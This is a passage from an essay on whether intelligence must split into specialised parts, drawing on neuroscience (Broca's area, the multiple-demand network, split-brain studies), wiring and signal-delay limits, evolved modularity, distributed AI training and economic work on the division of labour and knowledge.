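This kind of overlap can come from averaging data across many brains. The exact position of a specialised region varies from person to person, so averaging can make two neighbouring regions look like one region with two jobs. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) analysed each person separately and found that Broca's area contains patches that respond quite specifically to language, surrounded by others that respond to a wide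 range of tasks.

The language patches belong to a larger network on the left side of the brain. In *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks*, Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) scanned 52 people as they read 12-word sentences and lists of pronounceable nonsense such as "knornepts gowled tror". In some of the six versions of the task, participants only pressed a button at the end, and in others they had to remember a word, answer a question or judge whether the content was positive. The same small areas responded more to sentences than to nonsense in every version. Their response was somewhat stronger when the task required thinking about meaning, but it depended mainly on whether language was present.

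### The multiple-demand network

The general-purpose patches around the language areas belong to what the neuroscientist John Duncan calls the multiple-demand network, which becomes more active when almost any task gets harder. In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, it responded to both sentences and nonsense as long as participants had a task to do. Its activity carried more information about which task they were doing, while activity in the language network carried more about what they were reading.

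In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020), Assem, Glasser and colleagues mapped the network in 449 people. They compared a hard memory task with an easy one, hard reasoning about shapes and textures with easy reasoning, and spoken arithmetic with listening to stories. They divided each half of the cortex into 180 areas. Ten of these formed a core that responded strongly in all three comparisons, and another 17 around them responded less strongly. The core areas are far apart but strongly connected to one another. The researchers propose that the network selects the pieces of a mental operation from other systems and assembles them.

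The network serves many domains but does not treat them all identically. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* describes activity within the same nine patches of cortex that overlaps strongly across demands but shifts somewhat from one to another. Jackson, Rich and colleagues (2025), in *Domain general frontoparietal regions show modality-dependent coding of auditory and visual rules*, found that these regions represent rules about sounds differently from rules about images.

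Scans show only which areas are active during a task, and brain damage is better evidence of whether the task depends on them. Woolgar, Duncan and colleagues, in *The multiple-demand system but not the language system supports fluid intelligence*, studied 80 patients, each with damage in one part of the brain. They used scans of healthy people to estimate how much of each patient's damage fell within each of these two systems. They then estimated how much fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, each patient had lost, by comparing test scores with what the patient's age and IQ before the damage predicted.

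More damage to the multiple-demand network correlated with a greater loss of fluid intelligence (−0.30), while damage to the language network had no detectable correlation with it (0.04). On a test of how many words patients could produce from a given first letter, language damage predicted worse scores (−0.28) and multiple-demand damage did not. This is a double dissociation in which one of the two systems is general. The results also make it less likely that language combines the work of specialised systems, as Carruthers suggested, though the study excluded patients with obvious language loss.

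A correlation of −0.30 explains only about 9 per cent of the variation between patients, so much else affects fluid intelligence. Other studies of brain damage also disagree about which brain regions it depends on. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients with 165 healthy people on a test of visual puzzles and found impairment only after damage to the frontal lobes, especially the right one. The multiple-demand network, by contrast, extends well beyond the frontal lobes. It is well established that some brain systems serve many kinds of task, but their exact boundaries are still uncertain.

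### Why mental test scores go together

Long before they could scan brains, psychologists had reason to suspect something general in the mind, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look unrelated. The g factor, a statistical summary of this tendency, accounts for nearly half of the differences between people across a varied set of tests, according to earlier work cited in *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, 2026). Duncan has argued that g and the frontal lobes' work of maintaining goals are the same thing. *Binet's Error* describes a task he devised to test this, in which people follow a few simple rules while letters and digits flash past. They often fail to follow a rule they understood and can remember.

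But g could have many causes. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the same correlations can arise if each test draws on many small, independent components of the mind. Suppose there are 100 components and each test uses 50 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share about 25 components, and if all the components vary equally between people, the two scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. A person's score on one test then helps predict their score on another, even though no component is general. Defenders of massive modularity can use this explanation too, since they allow modules to share parts.

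Han van der Maas and colleagues offered another explanation in 2006: abilities start out separate but help one another grow. For example, a child with a large vocabulary learns more from reading, and reading more enlarges the child's vocabulary. Scores on different tests would therefore become correlated over the years even if they were uncorrelated at the start.

The g factor also describes differences between people, not how one mind works. Expensive cars tend to have better engines, brakes and seats than cheap ones, but no part of the car produces general quality. So g is weak evidence for a single general mechanism. It is better evidence against a strict trade-off between abilities, because if being better at one thing made people worse at another, the correlations would be negative.

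Sozer and colleagues found evidence of both general and specific abilities in the brain. They studied 473 patients with brain damage and mapped the damage associated with poor language, memory, visual skill and mental speed. When they removed the influence of general intelligence (g) from the scores, the four maps overlapped significantly less, so part of the original overlap came from the contribution of g to every test.

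### Rewiring

Specialised brain regions are not necessarily built for the jobs they do. In 1996 Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported that the primary visual cortex, which handles signals from the eyes in sighted people, becomes active when blind people read braille with their fingers. A year later, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues showed that this activity contributes to reading and is not just a side effect. When they disrupted the visual areas with magnetic pulses, people who had been blind from early in life made more mistakes in reading by touch. The same pulses did not impair touch in sighted people.

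Brain damage can impair reading while leaving other abilities intact, which suggests that the brain has a specialised system for reading. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have produced such a system, so people evidently acquire it by learning to read.

The brain forms at least some of its specialised parts as needed, rather than relying only on a fixed set. There are limits, since genes influence where many regions form and a blind person's visual cortex does not take on just any task. Still, a region's specialisation in an adult shows what the region has come to do, and may be little evidence of what else it could have learned.

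### Hanson's toolbox

The economist Robin Hanson suggests on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that brains are general because they contain so many specialised parts, which reverses the usual argument. He starts with single-celled organisms, which have to make everything they need from whatever food is around. The cells that can live in many environments keep a large stock of enzymes, far more than they need in any one place. Keeping this stock takes a lot of resources, but it gives a cell many ways to do the same job, so chance changes can give some enzymes new uses while others keep the cell alive.

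Hanson thinks that human brains may work similarly, with a very large set of mental tools and some simple, general methods for finding useful combinations of them. Evolution does part of this search, each person does more by learning, and culture continues it by passing on good combinations. He notes that people use less of the brain as they master a task, and that after damage the brain can often find another way to do the same thing. He guesses that a simulated brain needed for only one job might manage with 50 to 90 per cent of its modules removed.

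Most of these observations would fit other theories as well. A brain made of uniform, flexible tissue would also become more efficient with practice and recover from some injuries. Hanson's account also needs a general method of searching for combinations. If Assem and colleagues are right about what the multiple-demand network does, it could plausibly carry out part of that search.

If Hanson is right, adding specialised tools makes a mind more general. Ten tools can form 45 pairs and 20 can form 190, though most pairs may be useless. Hanson expects AI to improve in much the same way, fairly steadily, as engineers collect more and better tools.

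### Split brains

The parts of a healthy brain work together so closely that it is hard to say what would make them separate minds. The case for separate minds is stronger in people whose corpus callosum has been cut. Surgeons sometimes cut this bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres, which connects the two halves of the brain, to control severe epilepsy. The left half controls the right hand and, in most people, speech, while the right half controls the left hand.

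In the 1960s Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga found that information given to one half of a split brain often fails to reach the other. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a patient who, with eyes closed, holds a comb in the left hand. The patient cannot say what it is, because the half that speaks has not received the information, but when asked to use the object, the patient combs their hair with it. The right half of the brain is then literally a sub-intelligence, since it recognises an object that the rest of the system does not.

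*Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about whether split-brain surgery leaves two minds in one head, gives several reasons for caution about many textbooks' conclusion that it does. Patients behave normally in company and say that they feel unchanged. In the tests so far, they can report that something has appeared anywhere in their field of view, and where, by speaking or with either hand. Some patients can also compare shapes across the two halves of the visual field, though most cannot.

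The reviewers describe three ways the halves might still cooperate. Deeper connections that the surgeon leaves intact may carry some information. Each half has some control over the arm on its own side. And the halves may learn to signal to each other through the body, for instance when one half moves the eyes slightly and the other notices.

Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) have since added evidence to this dispute in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*. They tested three patients whose corpus callosum surgeons had cut completely and one, BT, who had kept about a centimetre of it at the back. In one test, the experimenter touched one of the patient's fingers, and the patient had to indicate the same spot on either that hand or the other.

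| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct, same hand | Correct, other hand | Objects named by touch, left hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 5 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 5 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 1 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 5 |

The three patients with a complete cut did no better than chance when information had to cross from one half of the brain to the other. Bekir and colleagues take this as evidence against Yair Pinto and colleagues' earlier claim that split-brain patients can respond to anything they see with either hand. Some of the tests had very few trials. NR did well on others, so the operation does not affect everyone equally.

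BT showed no disconnection between the two halves of his brain in any test. The researchers had expected his remaining fibres, which normally carry visual information, to keep only his vision connected across the two halves. Santander, Bekir and colleagues report in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers* that brain scans showed activity in the two halves was still fully coordinated. He had about six years to adapt after surgery, whereas some earlier patients with similar remnants showed deficits when tested within months. He is one person, but his case suggests that a brain can learn to stay unified through a small fraction of its original connections.

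None of this settles whether a fully split brain contains one conscious mind or two. *An information integration theory of consciousness* holds that each half has its own private experience, because much more information flows within the halves than between them. *Visual integration across fixation* argues from experiments on a single patient that automatic processing divides while the conscious mind stays whole. De Haan and colleagues consider the evidence insufficient and propose a better experiment. A patient would choose freely among four options and show the choice by imagining something, which a scanner could read from each half separately. Two independent minds with no shared preferences would agree only about a quarter of the time.

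It is easier to tell whether the parts still act as one agent than how many of them are conscious. Acting as one agent requires shared aims and shared information, and split-brain patients apparently keep most of their shared aims despite losing much of the shared information. The two halves want the same food, have the same memories from before the operation and are in the same body, so each can observe what the other does. People whose largest brain connection has been cut therefore behave mostly normally at home, although they are clumsy in special tests. Parts that had developed with different aims might not cooperate so well after losing contact.

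### From modules to a ceiling

Evidence from the brain therefore supports part of premise 1. The brain contains specialised systems, at least for perception and language, as well as systems that contribute to a wide range of tasks. Its parts normally act together. An argument for a ceiling on general ability must also show that specialisation stops a mind from improving further.

Human intelligence has limits, but a brain must fit through the birth canal and run on the energy a person can get from food, and these constraints would also limit a completely uniform brain. Showing that specialisation causes the limits would require comparing brains with the same resources but different degrees of specialisation, and finding that the more specialised ones stopped improving sooner. Human brains do not vary enough for that comparison.

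The missing step is the claim that the benefit of adding, improving or connecting parts shrinks towards nothing as a mind gets larger. Scans and injuries show how adult brains of roughly one size divide their work, but not what would happen to a mind that could keep adding tissue, redesign its connections and make new specialised parts as needed.

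## Why growing systems divide into parts

Premise 2 is that coordinating a system's parts takes more resources as the system grows, until the parts work largely alone. Part of the reason is physical. Brains and computers both have to move information between their parts, which takes wires, energy and time, and larger systems need more of each.

### The cost of wiring

If each of n units has a direct link to every other, the system needs n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten units need 45 links and 1,000 units need 499,500, so multiplying the number of units by 100 multiplies the number of links by about 11,000.

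Suppose the 1,000 units instead form ten groups of 100, with every possible link inside each group but only one link between each pair of groups. Each group needs 4,950 links, and the 45 pairs of groups need one each, for a total of 49,545. That is about a tenth as many as linking every pair of units would require. If ten units form a group, ten groups form a larger group, and ten of those form the whole, the system needs only 4,995 links. If it keeps growing in this pattern, the number of links stays below five per unit, however large the system becomes.

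The amount of wiring is therefore a strong reason to divide a large system, and division can keep that amount under control. But units in different groups lose direct contact. With ten groups of 100 units, a single link between two groups has to serve all 10,000 pairs of units across them. This does little harm if those units rarely need each other's results, but the harm becomes large as the need becomes constant.

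The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon thought that most complex systems are of the first kind. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), he pointed out that they often consist of parts within parts, as cells make up tissues and tissues make up organs. He called such systems nearly decomposable. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of his paper, explains that interactions within each part are stronger than interactions between parts, so in the short run each part behaves almost independently. At a newspaper, for example, the sports reporters may talk to one another all afternoon but need to hear from the politics desk only once, when the editors share out the pages.

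### Simon's watchmakers

Simon also argued that complex systems are much more likely to arise if they have stable parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 pieces. Customers keep telephoning, and when Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls apart and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

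Simon estimated that if there is one chance in a hundred of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a piece, Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. His calculation was rough, and an exact one on the same assumptions gives about 2,000. The ratio depends heavily on how often the telephone rings:

| Chance of interruption per piece | Steps per watch, Tempus | Steps per watch, Hora |
| --- | --- | --- |
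| 1 in 100 | About 2,300,000 | 1,174 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,720 | 1,116 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,052 | 1,111 |

When interruptions are rare enough, Tempus is slightly faster, because Hora has the extra work of joining his units together. Simon did not treat the figures as serious estimates for evolution, though he thought they understated the advantage of stable parts there.

Software engineers can save their work at every step, so they lose little when ordinary interruptions occur. But they face a similar problem when they change a program, because a change to one part of a tightly connected design can break any other part. An AI that rewrites itself would have the same reason to keep its parts fairly separate. This is an argument for dividing a system so that it can keep improving, which is the opposite of what premise 2 requires.

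### Large brains

In *Neuronal interconnection as a function of brain size*, Ringo (1991) examined how wiring limits a growing brain. If each cell contacted a fixed share of the others, a brain with ten times as many cells would need a hundred times as many connections. Nerve fibres would take up much of the added volume, and the longer fibres would slow the brain down. The share of other cells that each cell contacts therefore has to fall as brains grow, and Ringo suggested that larger brains may specialise more as a result.

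Ringo and colleagues argued in *Time is of the essence* (1994) that delay is another reason for the brain to divide its work. They estimated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel along an average fibre between the temporal lobes on the two sides of the human brain. One crossing may not matter, but ten round trips would take at least half a second. They proposed that the brain avoids this delay by keeping everything needed for a detailed, urgent task in one half. Tasks that use overlapping circuits would end up in the same half, so the two halves would specialise.

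The estimated delay is realistic. *Interhemispheric Transfer Time Asymmetry of Visual Information Depends on Eye Dominance* reports that visual information in left-handed people takes an average of about 22 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres at the back of the head and 9 milliseconds nearer the middle.

The prediction about wiring also has some support. Hänggi, Fövenyi and colleagues (2014), in *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, used scans to reconstruct the connections in 138 people's brains. Brains in the larger half of the sample had on average 16 per cent more volume than those in the smaller half. They had 20 per cent more connections within the hemispheres, but only 10 per cent more between them. However, the pattern reversed among the 12 smallest and 18 largest brains.

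The evidence that larger brains specialise more is weaker. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) compared 28 species, using a preference for one paw or hand as a sign of specialisation. If Ringo and colleagues were right, species with larger brains should have a smaller share of individuals with no preference, but brain size had no detectable effect on that share. Larger-brained species had more right-handed individuals and fewer left-handed ones, and only two of the study's six predictions held. However, limb preference is only one kind of specialisation, and primates made up much of the sample.

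Even where larger brains do divide into more parts, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the division may help them cope with their size without making them more intelligent. A cow's brain is more than a hundred times as large as a mouse's, so with the same design its neurons would be less well connected. Grouping neurons that do similar work reduces the need for long connections, but the cow is no cleverer than the mouse.

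The long connections that remain seem to be valuable. In a study of 29 people described in the same article, those with the most direct and rapid communication between brain areas had the best working memory. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it suggests that a brain loses some ability when it limits its wiring. That fits premise 2 better than the example of the watchmakers does.

### Evolving modules on a computer

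Biologists simulate how brains evolve modules because they cannot watch it happen. They start with random networks, copy the ones that do best at a task, make small random changes to the copies, and repeat for thousands of generations. If the task never changes, the resulting networks usually have no clear modules. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* notes that even a network that starts out modular soon gains connections that make it fitter and less modular.

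In 2005 Kashtan and Alon evolved networks with modules by repeatedly changing the overall goal while keeping the smaller problems within it the same. A network might first have to report whether there is an object on both the left and the right, and later whether there is one on either side. The networks evolved a module for each smaller problem and adapted to each new goal by quickly rewiring the connections between modules. In their explanation, changing goals push the population towards designs that need only a few changes to solve any of the goals well.

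*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) showed that modules can evolve even when the goal stays the same, if shorter wiring is an advantage. The networks were given eight pixels as input and had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured only correct answers, while in another it also gave some advantage to networks with shorter total wiring.

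| After 25,000 generations | Correct answers only | Correct answers and short wiring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modularity score (Q) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Typical share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt to "either side" | 65 | 3 |

Q measures how many more connections fall within modules than would by chance. The networks penalised for their wiring had higher Q scores even on a problem that required information from all eight pixels at once, though the difference was smaller. In later simulations, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues found that penalising connections also leads to modules within modules, which make networks adapt faster still (*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, 2015).

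Specialisation can also come before modules. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* describes simulations in which one set of genes must produce different patterns of activity in different conditions, as it does in different parts of an animal's body. Modules then evolve because they keep the patterns from interfering with each other.

These networks are tiny, and their task already consists of two separate problems, one for the object on the left and one for the object on the right. But the experiments show that a penalty on wiring can by itself divide a network without making it worse. The penalised networks answered more accurately and adapted about 20 times faster than those without the penalty. Their modules still contributed to a single answer, because selection acted on the whole network. The simulations support the claim that growing systems divide, but not the claim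 that the parts end up working for themselves.

### Separate wiring and separate work

Parts with separate wiring don't necessarily do different work. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this with two artificial networks of 100 neurons, each of which received an image of one handwritten digit. The pair had to output the first network's digit if both digits were odd or both were even, and the second network's digit otherwise. The obvious division of labour is for each network to recognise its own digit and send the other only a signal of whether that digit is odd or even.

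Béna and Goodman varied the number of links between two networks, out of a possible 10,000 in each direction. They measured specialisation in three ways, one of which was to test how well each network's output could identify each digit. On two of the measures, specialisation began to rise only when fewer than 1 per cent of the links were present. With about 18 per cent present, the pair still counted as highly modular in structure but showed little or no specialisation.

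*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) also varied the size of the networks and the relationship between the digits. The networks specialised most when neurons and links were scarce, and least when knowing one digit helped to predict the other. When both networks received both digits, they specialised only if each was too small to recognise both by itself.

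In these experiments, giving each part more neurons made it less specialised, because it could do the whole job alone, so growth does not always lead to specialisation. How specialised the parts become depends on how large they are compared with the work. A mind will still have a reason to specialise if it takes on harder problems as fast as it gains resources, but it may be able to use more generalist parts if its resources grow faster.

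### Signals and processing steps

Delay can divide a system even if wiring costs nothing. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, measures this with the ratio

S = L / (v × t)

where L is the length of the system, v is the speed of its signals and t is the time it takes for one processing step. S is the number of steps a part can complete while a signal crosses the system. If S is about 1 or less, every part can use the others' latest results. If it is 1,000, a part that asks a question of the far side has to wait 2,000 steps for the answer.

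The brain figures below come from Sandberg's paper, and the chip and planet figures come from his blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* The data centre is an illustrative example in which signals travel through optical fibre.

| System | Length | Signal speed | One step | Steps per crossing (S) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human brain | 10 cm | 100 m/s | 1 millisecond | 1 |
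| Chip | 1 cm | 30,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 0.3 |
| Data centre | 300 m | 200,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 1,500 |
| Planet-sized machine | 12,000 km | 300,000 km/s | 1 nanosecond | 40 million |

A machine can become more divided in this sense without getting larger. If engineers make its processors ten times faster, they take ten times as many steps in the time a signal needs to cross the machine. In his post, Sandberg calculates that parts which take a step every nanosecond can stay closely synchronised only across a few centimetres, while a system the size of a planet could stay synchronised at about 25 steps a second. An AI that improves itself by speeding up its hardware therefore runs into the problem that premise 2 describes.

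But not every decision needs to happen at the speed of the smallest parts. A human mind acts as a whole over a few tenths of a second, much more slowly than a single neuron fires. Sandberg points out that a machine with light-speed signals could be up to 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of the Earth, and still act as a whole at that pace. A processor with nanosecond steps could do 100 million steps of local work in the tenth of a second between joint decisions.

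Sandberg's solution is a hierarchy. Small parts stay closely in step internally and exchange results with their neighbours less often. Groups of parts exchange results more slowly still, and the highest level sets the general direction. He thinks the brain already works somewhat like this. Fast, low-level systems handle most perception and movement, and slower ones step in when necessary. People still feel like a single mind, even though the conscious part may become aware of an action several tenths of a second after other parts have begun it. Sandberg conjectures that more levels could hold much larger minds together. Nobody has built such a mind, but the newspaper and the brain both stay unified without constant contact between all their parts.

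### Training one model in many places

AI developers have already run into a practical version of this problem. In ordinary training on many machines, each machine processes different data, and after every step they exchange their proposed changes to the model. Each machine then applies the average of these changes, so the copies stay identical. For a model with 10 billion adjustable numbers, the changes take up about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Sending them once over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds.

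Most of this wait comes from limited bandwidth (the amount of data a connection can carry per second), not from the travel time of light. Sandberg quotes an old networking saying that money can cure bandwidth problems, but delay is harder because the speed of light is fixed. Synchronising less often during training can also avoid much of the traffic.

In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method for training a language model across groups of machines that communicate infrequently. Eight groups each train their own copy of the model for hundreds of steps, then combine their changes and start again from the merged model. In the researchers' tests, this worked as well as synchronising at every step, with 500 times less communication. The following year, the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter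 model, on machines across three continents.

Between exchanges, each group of machines works alone on data that the others have not seen, and its copy of the model diverges from theirs. Merging the copies then gives each one some of what the others have learned. The method uses separation to build one general model rather than a set of specialists. The copies must stay similar enough to merge, so the method would not suit parts with very different designs.

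### Limits that machines escape and limits they keep

The limits of biological brains, such as the size of the birth canal and the energy in food, are a poor guide to the limits of machines. Scientific American reports that the brain makes up 2 per cent of a person's weight but uses 20 per cent of the energy the body burns at rest. Doubling the width of a nerve fibre doubles its energy use but speeds up its signals by only about 40 per cent. Fibres can't get much thinner either, because below about 150 to 200 nanometres they begin to fire at random. *Evolution of the human brain* estimates the largest useful size for a biological brain at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human average.

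A computer can fill a warehouse and draw power from the grid, and signals in optical fibre travel about two million times as fast as those in a nerve that conducts at 100 metres per second. Engineers can also redesign the whole system, while evolution has to modify what already exists. These are good reasons not to infer a limit for machines from the size of human brains.

It does not remove the need to divide, because long wires still limit machines. Plus quotes the computer scientist Daniel Greenfield, who says that a chip with badly placed components has many long wires, which make it slow, expensive and wasteful of energy. Wiring also takes up most of the space in Zeus, Sandberg's design for a planet-sized computer with a radius of 9,000 kilometres. Each processing unit has about 100 links, and only one in a hundred goes to a distant unit, but these long links take up about 2,200 times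 as much space as the processors. The processors form a layer about 1,350 metres deep at the surface, and wiring fills nearly everything beneath it.

Heat also limits size, because a sphere twice as wide has eight times the volume but only four times the surface from which to lose heat. Sandberg calculates that a solid computer producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, and cooled only by radiation from its surface, would melt if its radius exceeded 29 centimetres. At the power density of a human brain, the radius could reach about two kilometres. Pumping coolant through the computer would help, but the pipes take up room and lengthen the signal paths.

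A designer can also reduce heat by running the processors more slowly. Sandberg finds that, with some kinds of hardware, cutting the speed to about 3 per cent of the original cuts heat a thousandfold, which lets the whole machine be a thousand times wider. Slower parts can stay synchronised over a greater distance, but only about 30 times greater, so the machine would contain about 30,000 times as many separately synchronised parts. It could do more computing in total, but it would be less unified.

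None of these limits is close to the size of a human brain. They are good evidence that a very large machine would have to be divided into parts, but we can infer almost nothing from them about how intelligent it could become.

### What delay does to the parts

Communication delay forces distant parts to act alone for a while, but it does not by itself make them different. Suppose engineers install the same AI program on Earth and on Mars, which a signal from Earth takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach. If a dust storm hits the Martian base, the copy there has to respond before a reply from Earth could arrive, so it temporarily becomes a sub-intelligence. But both copies can still have the same skills, and within half an hour both can have a record of the storm.

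The copies have a reason to specialise if storage space is also limited. If the computer on Mars can hold only part of the program, it should keep the part that handles dust storms and leave tax law on Earth. The argument about the two halves of the brain also has to assume limited space. Delay explains why an urgent task belongs in one half, but a brain with unlimited room could have circuits for that task in both halves. The need for limited space fits what Béna and Goodman found when they made their networks smaller.

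How much delay harms general ability depends on the problem. In the planet-sized machine, sending a question across the full width and getting an answer back takes about 0.08 seconds. Ten such exchanges, one after another, add less than a second to a problem, while a million add about 22 hours. The machine can avoid most of that delay by gathering the relevant information in one place, if the problem fits there. Premise 2 therefore holds for problems that are too large for any one part and too interconnected to split up. For other problems, the parts can work alone most of the time and still share what they find.

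Delay also doesn't by itself give the parts new goals. Two copies that start with the same goals will still have them after an hour without contact, unless something they learn in that hour changes what they want. The section on alignment covers whether they would keep the same values through much longer separations.

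## Division of knowledge among people

A modern economy makes things that no one could make alone, and each person understands only a small part of how they are made. People who expect intelligence to divide into specialised parts often cite this as their second example, after the brain, because societies became more capable as their members specialised. Economists have studied the causes of that change closely, so we can ask whether the same causes would affect an AI.

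### From the pin factory to coordination costs

Adam Smith began *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with the division of labour, which he credited with most of the improvement in workers' productivity. In his pin factory, one worker draws out the wire, another straightens it and another cuts it. Smith thought the size of the market was the main limit on this division. A village that buys few pins cannot keep a full-time wire-straightener busy. He also thought a lifetime spent on a few simple operations makes a worker "stupid and ignorant", so he did not expect each worker to become more capable as the factory became more productive.

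Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argue that the cost of coordinating specialists usually limits specialisation more than the size of the market does. A large city has many paediatricians with nearly the same skills, and enough patients for each to concentrate on a single disease. But parents often don't know what is wrong with a child and would have to visit several doctors to find out. Paediatricians do specialise in liver disease and cancer, where the extra knowledge is worth the trouble. Becker and Murphy apply the same reasoning to Adam Smith's example of pin-making. England had several pin factories, which could have merged and divided the work more finely. If they stayed separate because merging would have cost more than it gained, coordination costs, not the size of the market, limited specialisation there too. Becker and Murphy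 admit that differences in quality or separate local markets could also explain such cases.

They describe several coordination costs. Each member of a large team gets only a small share of what it produces, so has more reason to shirk. A worker whose task is essential to the others can hold out for a larger share. Misunderstandings and breakdowns are also more likely in larger teams.

### The best size of a team

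In Becker and Murphy's model, all workers start out identical and a team has to complete every task to produce anything. Workers in a larger team each take on fewer tasks and become better at them. Net output per worker is therefore

y = B(n) − C(n)

where n is the number of workers, B is the output that each one's specialised skill makes possible and C is each one's share of the coordination cost. As an illustration, suppose B is 10√n and C is n.

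| Team size | Output from skill | Coordination cost | Net output per worker | Net output if coordination costs half as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 18 |
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 400 | 200 | 400 | −200 | 0 |

In a team of n workers, an extra member adds about 5/√n to each worker's output and 1 to each worker's coordination cost. These are equal at the best team size, 25. If the coordination cost falls by half, the best size rises to 100 and net output per worker doubles from 25 to 50. Each worker then covers a quarter as many tasks as before.

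In this model, better coordination leads to more specialisation. The workers can be so specialised only because they work together so well, which conflicts with the assumption in Premise 2 that specialised parts drift into working alone. An AI that improved communication between its parts might therefore become more productive overall as those parts became more specialised.

Greater knowledge has a similar effect. If it doubles the output due to skill from 10√n to 20√n while the coordination cost stays at n, the best team size is again 100, and output per worker rises to 100. Becker and Murphy think that growing knowledge and cheaper coordination explain most of the specialisation of the past few centuries. Probably no more than 15 per cent of American physicians in the nineteenth century were specialists, compared with over 75 per cent when Becker and Murphy were writing.

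Output per worker has a ceiling in the model if knowledge and the cost of coordination both stay fixed. In the original example, it cannot exceed 25 however the workers are arranged. But workers can put some of their output into learning, which raises output by making specialisation more productive. The highest possible output per worker in the example grows with the square of the number in front of √n. If doubling knowledge raises that number by about 41 per cent, output also doubles and growth can continue at a steady rate. Growth fades if the effect is smaller and speeds up if it is larger.

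Becker and Murphy find the same three outcomes in their general model. They contrast it with Yang and Borland's model, in which growth must eventually slow because the gains from dividing labour run out. Economic theory therefore allows, but doesn't require, a ceiling on what specialists can achieve together.

### Knowledge of time and place

Even a person who could learn every trade would lack most of the facts needed to run an economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) called these facts "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper who knows which steamers are about to sail half empty and a foreman who knows which machine is idle are each sub-intelligences within the economy.

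Hayek argued that a central planning board could never gather all this knowledge. It would have to work from statistics, which combine items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may be what matters for a decision. Conditions also change every day. People on the spot therefore have to make the decisions, but they still need some way to fit their plans in with everyone else's.

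Hayek argued that prices do much to coordinate people who each know different things. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price goes up. Manufacturers all over the world then use less tin or switch to substitutes, and the makers of those substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Such a market coordinates millions of people, but it does not act as one agent, because it has no common aim and no member who can see the whole of it.

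Hayek's argument applies only partly to AI. He accepted that a well-chosen body of experts might command all the best scientific knowledge, so his argument gives no reason to think an AI scientist must divide into specialised parts. He also considered it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the facts could reach the same solution as the market. But he thought such a mind would still need something like prices to avoid reconsidering its entire plan after every small change.

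An AI with sensors on every ship could also collect full records instead of statistics. Some local knowledge would still be out of reach because it changes too fast, costs too much to send or exists only in people's heads. Becker and Murphy add that people acquire specialised knowledge partly because they can earn more with it. A planner who removed that reward would find less knowledge to collect.

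### The burden of knowledge

Scientific knowledge has become divided too, mainly because it takes so long to learn. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*, starts from Newton's remark that he saw further by standing on the shoulders of giants. New inventors must first learn what others have discovered, which takes longer as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer or learn a narrower field, and those who choose a narrower field have more need of partners.

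Jones tested this on American patents from 1975 to 1999, using public records to find the ages of about 55,000 inventors. The average age at first invention rose by 0.66 years a decade. Inventors also became less likely to change fields from one patent to the next, which Jones interprets as a rise in specialisation of about 6 per cent a decade. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Team size grew in all 36 technological categories he examined, and switching between fields declined in 34.

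The figures for teams are the most direct. For specialisation, Jones could use only inventors who applied for another patent within three years and who worked alone, because someone who changes fields with a team may be relying on a partner's knowledge. The inventors whose ages he found were not a random sample either.

The invention of the microprocessor shows how narrow experts depend on others. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the design into a working chip. They needed Federico Faggin, perhaps the only person in the world who did.

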